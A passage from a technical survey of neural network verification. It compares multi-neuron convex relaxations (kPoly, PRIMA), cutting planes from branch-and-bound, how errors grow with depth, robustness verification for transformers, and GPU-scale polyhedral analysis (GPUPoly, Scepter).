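| k | Sign combinations | Input constraints | Dimensions of the hull | Possible groups among 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 499,500 |
| 3 | 8 | 26 | 6 | 166,167,000 |
| 4 | 16 | 80 | 8 | 4.1 × 10^10 |
| 5 | 32 | 242 | 10 | 8.3 × 10^12 |

kPoly puts each neuron in only one group, so 1,000 neurons give about 333 groups of three. For k = 5 it avoids the ten-dimensional hull by computing a separate hull for each of the ten triples in a group, or 2,000 hulls in all.

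kPoly and PRIMA bring back polyhedra, but over small groups of neurons that have to be chosen. ELINA's blocks follow from the program's code, so it loses no precision by treating them separately. In a dense layer, every neuron shares inputs with every other, so any division into small groups discards constraints between neurons in different groups, as Astrée's fixed packs can do with program variables.

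Singh and colleagues group the neurons whose triangle relaxations have the largest areas, since these lose the most precision. Choosing groups this way rather than at random made little difference in their only test of it. On 100 images with a convolutional MNIST network, kPoly certified 35 with this grouping, 34 with random groups and 20 with triangles alone.

*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) lets groups overlap. It divides a layer into sets, of up to 100 neurons in the published tests, then picks many groups of three within each set, with a limit on how many neurons two groups may share. A set of 100 neurons contains 161,700 triples. If two triples may share at most one neuron, PRIMA can use no more than 1,650 of them, because the set has 4,950 pairs and each triple contains three pairs that no other triple can contain. kPoly would form only 33 triples from the same set,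 because its groups don't overlap.

*Boosting Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification* points out that the constraints from some groups can follow from those of others, so computing hulls for the redundant groups wastes time. It also notes that the grouping settings in kPoly and PRIMA are chosen by trial and error, and that settings that work well for one layer may work badly for another.

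### PRIMA's faster hulls

Müller and colleagues report that computing the exact hull for one group of four ReLUs takes several minutes. PRIMA approximates it in under 50 milliseconds, partly by adding the output variables one at a time.

PRIMA first cuts the diamond along x3 = 0 and then along x4 = 0. In the half where x3 ≤ 0, it adds only x6 and joins the two pieces, which requires computing a hull in three dimensions instead of four. One face of this hull is 2·x6 − x4 ≤ 2 + x3. In the half where x3 ≥ 0, the corresponding face is 2·x6 − x4 ≤ 2 − x3. PRIMA then adds x5, which is 0 in the first half and x3 in the second, and joins the halves, so that both faces become the joint constraint.

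PRIMA also computes each join faster. It translates the join into an intersection of two other polyhedra, in which corners and faces have swapped roles. The standard method adds the inequalities of one polyhedron to the other one by one, and each step can square the number of corners. PRIMA adds them all at once and may miss some corners of the intersection. Missing corners shrink the intersection, which enlarges the hull when it is translated back, so the result is looser but still sound. The method is exact in up to three dimensions.

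On one MNIST image with about 400 groups of three neurons, PRIMA's hulls were on average 200 times faster to compute than exact ones. They were only a few percent larger in volume and had about a quarter as many constraints, which also made the linear programs faster to solve. Both kinds of hull had on average a third of the volume enclosed by separate triangles for each neuron.

PRIMA also works for sigmoid and tanh. For these functions, computing the exact hull for three neurons can take minutes, while PRIMA computes an approximate one in 10 milliseconds. Even at that speed, processing every triple in a layer of 1,000 neurons would take 19 days on a single processor.

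### Certified images and running times

Singh and colleagues measured the effect of joint constraints over many layers by running kPoly on an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons. The box around the ten outputs had a volume of 4.5 × 10^14 with triangles, 5.1 × 10^7 with pairs and 3.0 × 10^5 with triples. The sides of the box were about eight times shorter on average with triples than with triangles.

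The next table gives the share of correctly classified images among the first 1,000 test images that each verifier certified, and the average time per image. The upper limit is the largest share that any verifier could reach, as far as Müller and colleagues could determine. The first four networks are fully connected and were trained in the ordinary way. "5 × 100" means five hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The times come from different computers, so small differences in time between kPoly and PRIMA mean little.

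| Network | Change per pixel | DeepPoly | kPoly | PRIMA | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 100 | 0.026 | 17%, 0.3 s | 46%, 307 s | 53%, 159 s | 88% |
| MNIST, 8 × 100 | 0.026 | 19%, 0.4 s | 39%, 171 s | 45%, 301 s | 87% |
| MNIST, 5 × 200 | 0.015 | 30%, 0.5 s | 59%, 187 s | 71%, 224 s | 93% |
| MNIST, 8 × 200 | 0.015 | 27%, 0.9 s | 53%, 464 s | 66%, 395 s | 96% |
| MNIST, convolutional, DiffAI | 0.3 | 77%, 21 s | 79%, 40 s | 83%, 11 s | 87% |
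| CIFAR-10, convolutional, adversarial | 2/255 | 67%, 43 s | 73%, 346 s | 77%, 176 s | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, certified | 8/255 | 84%, 12 s | 84%, 91 s | 86%, 64 s | 100% |

On the ordinary networks, PRIMA certified more than twice as many images as DeepPoly but took hundreds of times as long. It gained least on the networks with certified training, where DeepPoly already did well. On the fully connected networks, PRIMA spends much of its time solving extra optimization problems that narrow the ranges of hidden neurons. Both kPoly and PRIMA use an exact method for some of these ranges, so not all of the gain comes from joint constraints.

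For sigmoid and tanh networks, Müller and colleagues chose perturbations at which DeepPoly certified fewer than half of the images. On a tanh network with nine layers of 100 neurons, DeepPoly certified 18 of 98 images, while PRIMA certified 52 and took 183 seconds on average. On a sigmoid network with six layers of 200 neurons, DeepPoly certified 43 of 99 images and PRIMA certified 73.

Müller and colleagues also ran PRIMA on a network with 107,032 neurons that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. When each color value could change by 2/255, a GPU version of DeepPoly confined the predicted angle to an average range of 19.6 degrees, and PRIMA narrowed this to 16.5.

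β-CROWN, a verifier published at about the same time as PRIMA, splits ReLUs into cases on a GPU. On one CIFAR-10 network, PRIMA certified 57 of 100 images in an average of 88 seconds, and β-CROWN certified 43 in an average of 220 seconds. On a larger network, β-CROWN certified 46 and PRIMA 43, in about the same time. PRIMA solved its linear programs on a CPU, so the comparison depends partly on hardware.

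### One neuron and all its inputs

An analyzer can also be more precise than the triangle relaxation without grouping neurons. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues relate a ReLU's output to each of the inputs in its weighted sum, rather than only to the sum as the triangle does.

In the running example, x5 is max(0, x1 + x2) and x1 is at most 1, so x5 ≤ 1 + x2. Similarly, x6 is max(0, x1 − x2), so x6 ≤ 1 − x2. Each inequality concerns a single ReLU, but when the analyzer adds them, x2 cancels and the result is x7 ≤ 2, the true maximum.

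A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, so the method adds only those that the current solution violates. In the PRIMA experiments, the strongest verifier of this kind, OptC2V, certified about as many images as kPoly on the four fully connected networks. On the 8 × 200 network, OptC2V took almost an hour per image.

### Functions that triangles cannot bound exactly

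A network's designer could try to avoid this problem by finding another network that computes the same function but that the triangle relaxation can analyze more precisely. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied when this is possible in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. They call an analysis precise for a network if it finds the exact output range on every box of inputs.

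For functions of one input, tighter relaxations make precise analysis possible in more cases. Every piecewise linear function that only rises or only falls has a network that intervals can analyze precisely, but |x| has none. With DeepPoly or the triangle, every convex piecewise linear function also has such a network. The triangle allows more choice of network, because each ReLU in a one-layer network for a convex function with many bends can open to the left or to the right. Only one of these networks works with DeepPoly if it always uses the lower line y ≥ 0. A joint relaxation of a whole layer can handle every piecewise linear function.

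With two inputs, the triangle does not give exact bounds even for the maximum, max(x, y) = y + max(0, x − y). If x and y range over [0, 1], then x − y ranges over [−1, 1], and the triangle allows the ReLU's output to be as high as 0.5 when x = y. The upper bound on max(x, y) at x = y = 1 is therefore 1.5, while the true value is 1.

Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for this function avoids the problem. Such a network has only finitely many lines along which its ReLUs switch on or off, so some small square on the diagonal contains no switching except exactly where x = y. Inside that square, replacing the whole network with the single-ReLU formula does not loosen the triangle's bounds. The formula's upper bound is too high, so the network's must be too.

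The theorem concerns exact bounds on all boxes, so it does not rule out proving a particular property on a particular box. An error of ½ may be too small to affect the proof, and a verifier can also remove it by splitting the ReLU at x = y.

### A limit for groups of any size

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, asked whether larger groups could eliminate the error. They proved that even an ideal analyzer that takes the exact convex hull of each whole layer, however much computation that takes, can have arbitrarily large error. They formalized all their proofs in Lean.

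In their example, two inputs range over [−1, 1] and the first layer computes

u1 = max(0, −x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5) and u2 = max(0, −x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5).

The pair (u1, u2) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2), but never (1, 1). Any convex enclosure must still include (1, 1), because it lies halfway between the other two points. The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is at least 1 for every input to the network but 0 at (1, 1), so the ideal analyzer's lower bound is at most 0. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 increases the error by the same factor.

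Relaxing several layers together does not remove the limit. A single hull over the whole network would be exact, but Mao and colleagues show that a hull over any fixed smaller fraction of the layers, even 99%, fails on some network. They build such networks by inserting layers that pass their values on unchanged, until no single hull can span both the first part and the last. The result also holds for sigmoid and tanh.

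The ideal analyzer finds the exact bounds for max(x, y), but a much weaker analyzer can find them too. It has to relate the output of the ReLU, max(0, x − y), to y as well as to x − y. kPoly and PRIMA would not find this constraint, because they group only unstable neurons and this network has just one.

Mao and colleagues also prove that any ReLU network can be rewritten as an equivalent one whose output the ideal analyzer bounds exactly on a given region. Their construction adds layers that clip the output to its true range. This guarantee is weaker than precision on every box, and plain intervals can achieve it with the same clipping. The max(x, y) example is therefore better evidence that joint relaxations can do more than triangles.

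Their result on splitting may matter more for practical verifiers. They compare two exact verifiers that split unstable ReLUs into cases. One uses triangles and stops only when every neuron in a case is stable. The other uses the ideal analyzer and can often stop earlier. In the worst case, the second never needs more cases than the first, and on some networks it needs exponentially fewer. However, the comparison counts cases rather than running time, and each case takes far longer with whole-layer hulls.

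### Cutting planes from solved cases

Recent verifiers that split ReLUs into cases also use joint constraints, known as cutting planes or cuts. A cut is an extra linear inequality that tightens a relaxation without removing any actual solution. GCP-CROWN, an extension of CROWN, takes its cuts from a general-purpose mixed-integer solver and applies them by bound propagation on a GPU. On large networks, the solver may not return any cuts before time runs out.

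*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) derives cuts from cases the verifier has already solved. Its method, BICCOS, gives every unstable ReLU an indicator that is 1 when the ReLU is active and 0 when it is inactive. The relaxation lets the indicator take any value from 0 to 1.

The harder property of the running network, x11 > x13, shows how this works. Let a and b be the indicators for the ReLUs on x3 and x4. The relaxation includes x5 ≤ 2a and x6 ≤ 2b, and it reaches x7 = 3 only when a + b = 1.5. Now suppose the verifier examines the case where both ReLUs are active. There x7 equals 2·x1, which is at most 2, so the property holds. Any counterexample must have at least one of the two inactive, and BICCOS records this as the cut

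a + b ≤ 1.

In all the remaining cases, x7 ≤ 2a + 2b ≤ 2, which proves the property without another split. The cut is false for some inputs, such as (1, 0), where both ReLUs are active, but the search can still use it because the verifier has already ruled out counterexamples there.

In general, if a solved case fixes some ReLUs as active and others as inactive, the cut is

(sum of indicators fixed at 1) − (sum of indicators fixed at 0) ≤ (number fixed at 1) − 1.

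A cut based on ten splits excludes only one of 1,024 combinations. BICCOS therefore tries to drop splits that the proof did not need. If three of the ten are enough, the shorter cut excludes one combination in eight. BICCOS also collects cuts before the main search starts by exploring many shallow search trees.

The relations in these cuts come from the search, so nobody has to choose groups of neurons in advance, and one cut can link neurons in different layers. According to Zhou and colleagues, BICCOS can generate hundreds of useful cuts per problem, including on the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet networks that were too large for solver-generated cuts. BICCOS is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the verification competition in 2024.

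## Transformers of increasing depth: how relaxation errors build on one another

DeepZ and DeepPoly lose precision only at nonlinear steps such as ReLU, but the error from one step can cause more error later. In the running network, for example, relaxing the first two ReLUs led DeepZ to relax the ReLU on x7 too, even though it is stable.

### A recurrence for one ReLU per layer

Suppose an analyzer has computed the range [−r, r] for a ReLU's input. DeepZ's parallelogram then has slope ½ and vertical height r/2, so even if we know the input exactly, the analysis allows an interval of length r/2 for the output.

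A chain of single neurons shows what happens to this gap over several layers. Let

z(k+1) = w·max(0, z(k)) + b(k),

where w is positive and each bias b(k) centers the next computed range on 0, so that every ReLU is unstable. Write r(k) for half the length of the computed range. Write g(k) for the gap, the length of the interval that the analysis allows for z(k) when the network's input is fixed. An exact analysis would have a gap of 0. The parallelogram halves the old gap and adds r(k)/2, and the weight multiplies the result:

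g(k+1) = w·(g(k) + r(k))/2.

The parallelogram's output runs from −r(k)/2 to r(k), so the next range follows

r(k+1) = ¾·w·r(k).

The table starts from r = 1 and g = 0.

| Layer | Half-range, w = 1 | Gap, w = 1 | Half-range, w = 1.6 | Gap, w = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 1.73 | 2.43 |
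| 4 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 2.07 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 2.49 | 4.32 |

The gap keeps growing with depth when w is above 4/3 and eventually shrinks toward zero when w is below it. With w = 1, it peaks in the second layer. With w = 1.6, the computed range after five layers is 4.98 long and the gap is 4.32, so fixing the input would narrow the range by only 13%.

In a chain this simple, the upper end of each computed range is still correct. The gap does more harm when later layers combine neurons whose terms should cancel. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, but on [−1, 1] DeepZ computes x + ¼ε1 − ¼ε2, which ranges over [−1.5, 1.5]. If a network repeats this step and multiplies by 0.8 each time, its true range shrinks by 20% per layer while DeepZ's range grows by 20%. Running interval analysis alongside DeepZ would fix this network, but not networks in general.

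The size of the perturbation determines how many layers it takes for the first ReLU to become unstable. Suppose the ranges in the chain are centered on 1 instead of 0, and w = 1.2. As long as the half-range stays below 1, every ReLU is stable and the analysis is exact. A half-range of 0.1 takes 13 layers to reach that limit, and one of 0.5 takes four.

The error also grows with the share of unstable neurons in a wide layer. Each new noise symbol appears in only one neuron, so the next weighted sum cannot cancel it, and the new errors add up in absolute value. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs and normally distributed Kaiming weights, the absolute weights add up to about 36. If all 1,000 inputs come from unstable ReLUs with half-range r, the new symbols alone contribute 36·r/4 = 9r to the next half-range. About 112 unstable neurons are enough to contribute r. Wider ranges then make more neurons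 unstable and each new error larger, although later layers can cancel part of the older errors.

In *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (2026), Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues study this kind of magnification for programs in general. They give conditions under which the imprecision of an analysis's output is at most a constant k times the imprecision of its input. The constants for consecutive steps cannot always be combined, because the properties that describe one step's output may not match those that the next step needs.

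The PRIMA experiments include two pairs of ReLU networks in which both networks have the same width and were tested at the same perturbation size, but one has five layers and the other has eight. PRIMA's share of certified images was lower on the eight-layer network by eight percentage points at width 100 and by five at width 200. DeepPoly's share and the upper limit for any verifier each differed by at most three points. Each network was trained separately, so depth may not explain the whole difference.

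### Attention multiplies uncertain values

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, represent each token (a word or part of a word) by a list of numbers called an embedding. Each layer first runs self-attention, which mixes information between tokens, and then applies an ordinary ReLU network to each token separately.

For self-attention, the layer computes three vectors per token by linear maps: a query q, a key k and a value v. The score of token j for token i is the dot product of qi and kj, divided by the square root of the vectors' length. The softmax function turns token i's scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

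aij = exp(sij) / (exp(si1) + … + exp(sin)).

The attention output for token i is the weighted average ai1·v1 + … + ain·vn. If the input can vary, so can the queries, keys and values. An analyzer must then multiply unknowns by each other twice, first queries by keys to compute the scores, and then attention weights by values to compute the average. In an ordinary ReLU network, it only multiplies unknowns by fixed weights.

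Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented the first verifier for transformers. It extends CROWN, so it needs a linear lower and upper bound for every operation. For a product xy with x in [lx, ux] and y in [ly, uy], the lower bound follows from the fact that x − lx and y − ly are both nonnegative, so their product is too. Multiplying out gives

xy ≥ ly·x + lx·y − lx·ly.

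In the same way, (x − lx)(uy − y) ≥ 0 gives

xy ≤ uy·x + lx·y − lx·uy.

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, show that the distance between xy and each of these planes, averaged uniformly over the box, is the product of the half-widths of the two ranges. Doubling both ranges therefore quadruples the error but only doubles the gap at a ReLU.

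Suppose the queries and keys have 64 entries, each of which can vary by ±0.1. An attention score is the sum of 64 products divided by 8, so its average distance from each bound is 64 × 0.01/8 = 0.08. If the entries can vary by ±0.2, the distance quadruples to 0.32. Small perturbations therefore cause very little error in the first attention layer, but once errors have widened the ranges, later layers magnify the errors faster than a ReLU network would.

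### Better planes for products

Shi and colleagues note that a second pair of planes, which touches the other two edges of the box, has the same average distance from xy. Neither pair is best in every case, and a plane between the two can give a tighter bound than either. For example, if x and y are the same unknown in [−1, 1], then xy is a square and lies in [0, 1]. The first lower bound, −x − y − 1, falls to −3 at x = y = 1, and the second, x + y − 1, falls to −3 at x = y = −1. The plane halfway between them is constant at −1.

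Two groups turned this observation into verifiers in 2026. Huang and colleagues mix the two planes in adjustable proportions and choose the proportions by gradient descent. They also tried planes tangent to a curved bound, which did less well. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, arrived at the same mixtures by another route. The tighter of two upper planes U1 and U2 can be written with a ReLU:

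min(U1, U2) = U1 − max(0, U1 − U2).

Replacing the ReLU with a lower line of slope α gives the plane (1 − α)·U1 + α·U2. Choosing a plane therefore means choosing a slope, as DeepPoly and α-CROWN already do for ordinary ReLUs. Liu and colleagues' tool, BuFFeT, has one version that sets each slope to 0 or 1 by DeepPoly's area rule and another that searches for the best slopes.

### Products of zonotopes

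Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, built the verifier DeepT on zonotopes instead. If x has center cx and coefficients ai, and y has center cy and coefficients bi, then

xy = cx·cy + Σ (cx·bi + cy·ai)·εi + Σ ai·bj·εi·εj.

The first two parts fit into a zonotope exactly. The last part contains products of noise symbols, which do not fit, so an analyzer has to enclose them in an interval and represent that interval with a new noise symbol.

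A quick bound on the last part is the product of the two half-widths, which is also the average error of the planes. Bounding each pair of noise symbols separately is tighter, because εi·εi lies in [0, 1] instead of [−1, 1]. In the example where x and y are the same unknown, this gives the exact range, [0, 1]. But with 5,000 noise symbols, each product has 12.5 million different pairs. Polynomial zonotopes can be multiplied exactly, as *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) notes, but the number of terms grows with every multiplication.

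DeepT also extends zonotopes to represent more kinds of input region. Researchers usually perturb the embedding of one word and limit the size of the change with one of three norms. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes of all the entries, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any entry. Of the three resulting regions, ordinary zonotopes represent only the ℓ∞ region exactly, since it is a box. With 256 entries, the smallest box around an ℓ2 ball has corners 16 times as far from the center as the ball's surface. DeepT's multi-norm zonotopes therefore include a second kind of noise symbol, whose values are limited jointly by the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm.

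### Bounds on softmax

Shi and colleagues bound softmax one step at a time. They enclose each exponential between two lines, add these bounds to bound the denominator, enclose the reciprocal between two lines, and multiply by the numerator using the product rule. Each nonlinear step adds a gap between the bounds and the true values, and the final bounds may not reflect that the numerator is also part of the denominator.

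Interval arithmetic can bound a softmax weight loosely because it ignores that the numerator also appears in the denominator. If two scores s1 and s2 each lie in [−1, 1], the numerator exp(s1) lies between 0.37 and 2.72, and the denominator exp(s1) + exp(s2) lies between 0.74 and 5.44. Dividing these intervals gives a range from 0.07 to 3.69, although no weight can exceed 1.

DeepT first divides the numerator and denominator by exp(si), which leaves

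ai = 1/(exp(s1 − si) + … + exp(sn − si)).

In the example, the first weight becomes 1/(1 + exp(s2 − s1)). Since s2 − s1 lies in [−2, 2], even intervals now give the exact range, 0.12 to 0.88. This form helps zonotopes more when the scores share noise symbols. A perturbation that raises all scores equally cancels in every difference and leaves the weights unchanged. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) also starts from exact score differences, to analyze networks that control physical systems.

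Bounding each attention weight separately is still not enough, because it ignores that the weights add up to 1. If both tokens have the value 10, their weighted average is always 10. But if each weight can lie anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88 independently of the other, the computed output can range from 2.4 to 17.6. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) lists a constraint on the sum of the weights among the techniques DeepT uses to improve its results.

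Tighter softmax bounds also help verifiers that use linear bounds. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) tested new softmax bounds on three MNIST networks with self-attention and on a language transformer. The new bounds made it possible to verify significantly more MNIST images than the existing linear bounds did.

### Every token depends on every other

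A perturbed word affects all positions after one attention layer, since every token's output averages over the whole sentence. From the second layer on, an analyzer has to treat every token as uncertain, even if only one word can change.

For n tokens and m steps of computation, back-substitution all the way to the input needs on the order of m²n² coefficient matrices, because it tracks each pair of positions. Shi and colleagues avoid this by computing bounds forward through attention layers. They bound every query, key and value directly by linear functions of the perturbed words, of which there are only one or two. For the other layers, they use back-substitution but stop at the most recent attention layer, where they use the forward bounds instead. This reduces the number of matrices to the order of m²n, or by a factor of 32 for a sentence of 32 tokens.

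They compared the options on small models, with ℓ2 changes to one word in Yelp reviews. Going forward throughout took 12 seconds and certified an average radius of 0.599. Going backward throughout took 140 seconds and certified 0.947. The mixture took 26 seconds and certified 0.946.

Zonotope analysis always runs forward through the network, but it accumulates noise symbols. In a transformer with 32 tokens, four attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) and 256 numbers per token, if DeepT added only one symbol for each score, each softmax weight and each output of the attention step, a layer would add 4,096 + 4,096 + 8,192 = 16,384 symbols. After three layers, the 8,192 numbers that represent the sentence would have about 400 million coefficients, or 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes each. The ReLU networks add more symbols, and the softmax needs larger temporary tables.

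DeepT therefore merges noise symbols as it goes, which saves time and memory but loses some of the relations between tokens. According to the instructions for the published code, eth-sri's *DeepT*, a GPU with 11 GB of memory is enough for the faster version, DeepT-Fast, and for the method of Shi and colleagues, but reproducing all of the paper's experiments takes 24 GB.

### Certified radii at one, two and three layers

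Shi and colleagues trained transformers of one to three layers to classify texts as positive or negative, using Yelp reviews and SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews. For ten correctly classified texts from each set, they searched for the largest change to one word's embedding that they could certify. They also searched the whole vocabulary for the nearest word that changes the answer, which gives an upper limit on the true radius. The table shows average ℓ2 radii.

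| Data | Layers | Intervals | Linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the answer | Linear bounds as a share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |
| SST | 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST | 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
| SST | 3 | 0.00000000067 | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |

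The distance to the nearest such word hardly changes with depth, so the deeper models do not seem much less robust to word changes. The certified radius still falls, by 85% on Yelp between one and three layers. With intervals, it shrinks by a factor of between 300 and 1,400 with each added layer. The distance to the nearest such word is only an upper limit on the true radius, and may be well above it, because the region also contains points that are not words.

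When two words can change at once, the certified radii are roughly half as large. On Yelp they fall from 0.290 for one layer to 0.035 for three.

Huang and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with newly trained models. Their best method raised the average certified ℓ2 radius for three layers from 0.130 to 0.142 on Yelp and from 0.271 to 0.279 on SST. It certified the largest radius of the three methods compared in 58 of 60 cases on Yelp and 44 of 50 on SST. Verifying one case at a fixed radius took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 for the older planes. The improvement in the computed ranges grew with each attention layer.

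How DeepT compares with the older method depends on which version of that method is used. Bonaert and colleagues report average certified radii up to 28 times larger than those of the state of the art, while Huang and colleagues write that DeepT is more efficient than back-substitution but does not verify more. They are probably using different baselines, since DeepT's published experiments compare it with the version that mixes forward and backward steps. That version is faster than full back-substitution but can be looser in deep models.

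### Depth at a fixed width of 512

Liu and colleagues varied the number of layers but kept the width at 512 and the number of attention heads at eight. They also tested TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of the language model BERT. Each of the ten models had 140 test cases, in which one word's embedding could change by a limited amount in the ℓ1 norm. The table gives the average time to find the largest certified radius on SST, using two GPUs.

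| Model | Shi and colleagues' method | BuFFeT, area rule | BuFFeT, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| 2 layers | 0.17 s | 0.26 s | 15 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 102 s |
| 6 layers | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s |
| TinyBERT, 4 layers | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |

The older method takes 190 times as long with six layers as with one. The number of coefficient matrices grows with the square of the depth, which would account for only a factor of 36. On SST, the optimized version of BuFFeT takes 65 to 97 times as long as the older method at every depth, because it repeats the analysis at each step of the search.

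The area rule's advantage in precision depends strongly on depth. With one layer, all three methods certify similar radii. With six layers, the area rule certifies radii up to 1.8 times as large as the older method's, and the optimized version up to 3.6 times. This fits the recurrence, in which a slightly smaller error at each product narrows the ranges in the next layer and so reduces the errors of the products there. An improvement of 24% per layer would compound to a factor of 3.6 over six layers. The area rule did worse than the older method in a few cases, and the optimized version did so once.

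### The largest certified transformers

The six-layer model of Liu and colleagues is the largest transformer in these 2026 experiments, with about 9 million weights, excluding word embeddings. TinyBERT has fewer weights in its layers but is closer to models used in practice because it comes from large-scale pretraining. DeepT's code already included a six-layer example in 2021, so five years of work have mostly increased the radii and added little depth.

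The size of the model a method can certify is little evidence of the method's precision, because a sound method can usually certify some radius, however small. Even interval analysis certifies three-layer models, but only for changes of less than a billionth. Radii are easiest to compare on three-layer models, where Huang and colleagues' best method certifies an average ℓ1 radius of 0.71 on Yelp and 1.55 on SST. If every entry can change separately, the radii are 0.011 and 0.021.

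Deployed language models are far larger than the six-layer model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and 175 billion parameters, nearly 20,000 times as many. Shi and colleagues used texts of at most 32 tokens in their main experiment, while current models process many thousands. The number of attention scores grows with the square of the text's length. Verification has scaled much better for convolutional networks. Singh and colleagues write in their 2025 monograph that abstract domains can handle networks with over 100 layers or millions of neurons.

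The certified models are also simpler in design. Shi and colleagues removed the division by the variance from layer normalization, a step that rescales each token's numbers, because this tightened the bounds with little loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues did the same in their standard models. All these models classify whole sentences, whereas a chatbot generates text one token at a time. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) presents ARC-Tran, a verifier for the decoder-only design that chatbots use. ARC-Tran covers inserted, deleted and swapped words as well as substitutions.

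A ball around an embedding is an imperfect model of changes in wording. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may contain few meaningful words. DeepT can instead certify that a classifier's answer stays the same when any or all words in a long sequence are replaced by synonyms. Checking every combination individually would take 100 to 1,000 times as long.

Methods that change the network can handle larger models. *CertViT* starts from pretrained image transformers, a family with 5 to 660 million parameters, and adjusts their weights to limit how far a change in the input can move the output. The guarantee applies to the adjusted network, whereas DeepT and BuFFeT analyze a network without changing it.

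## GPUPoly and Scepter: precise analysis of networks with millions of neurons

When DeepPoly expresses a layer's bounds in terms of an earlier layer's neurons, it needs one coefficient for each pair of neurons across the two layers. Two layers of 100,000 neurons have 10 billion such pairs, so the coefficients take 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. DeepPoly needs one matrix of this size for the lower bounds and another for the upper. If the next layer back is dense and equally wide, multiplying one of these matrices by that layer's weights takes 10^15 multiplications.

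GPUPoly has run the DeepPoly analysis on a network with almost a million neurons, and Scepter has run it on one with 13.6 million. Almost all of these neurons are in convolutional layers, where most of the coefficients are zero.

### Windows that widen

A one-dimensional example from Singh and colleagues, who developed Scepter, shows where the zeros are. A convolution with weights v0, v1 and v2 turns seven inputs x0, …, x6 into five values h0, …, h4. After a ReLU, a second convolution with weights w0, w1 and w2 produces three outputs. Suppose each ReLU has the lower line λj·hj and the second set of weights is nonnegative. The first output then satisfies

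y0 ≥ w0λ0·h0 + w1λ1·h1 + w2λ2·h2.

Each hj depends on three neighboring inputs. The windows of neighboring hj overlap, so the bound on y0 contains only the five inputs x0 to x4. The coefficient of x2 is w0λ0v2 + w1λ1v1 + w2λ2v0, with one term for each path from x2 to y0.

Each ReLU has a single input, so the ReLU step's coefficients form a diagonal matrix and the window stays the same size. But the positions no longer share weights. Before this step, the same three numbers describe the second convolution at all three positions. Afterwards, the first position has the coefficient w0λ0 where the second has w0λ1, so the analyzer has to store nine separate numbers.

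If a bound covers a window of width W, going back through a convolution with filter width f and stride s (the distance between filter positions) gives a window of width

(W − 1)·s + f.

With filters of width 3, the windows grow to 3, 5, 7 and 9 at stride 1, and to 3, 7, 15 and 31 at stride 2. The table shows the effect for layers with 32 × 32 positions and 64 channels (65,536 neurons), using 3 × 3 filters at stride 1. It ignores the windows that the image border cuts off.

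| Coefficients stored | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Filter weights, shared by all positions | 36,864 | 0.15 MB |
| Separate 3 × 3 windows, one layer back | 38 million | 151 MB |
| Separate 5 × 5 windows, two layers back | 105 million | 419 MB |
| Separate 11 × 11 windows, five layers back | 508 million | 2.0 GB |
| Every pair of neurons | 4.3 billion | 17 GB |

Depth therefore gradually removes the sparsity. After 16 such layers, more than half of the coefficients can be nonzero.

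### Dependence sets, patches and block tensors

The original DeepPoly program stored each nonzero coefficient together with the index of its neuron. This saves memory but is poorly suited to GPUs, which are fastest on dense arrays. GPUPoly, described by Müller, Serre and colleagues in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), solves this problem with dependence sets. A neuron's first dependence set contains the neurons it takes input from directly, its second contains the neurons that provide input to those, and so on. In a convolutional network, each set is a box that spans all channels, so GPUPoly can calculate its size and position with the window formula. It packs the coefficients for the box into a small dense array and skips the zeros outside it.

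In a residual network, the signal splits into branches that later rejoin. GPUPoly works backward through each branch separately, then adds the resulting coefficients at the point where the branches split.

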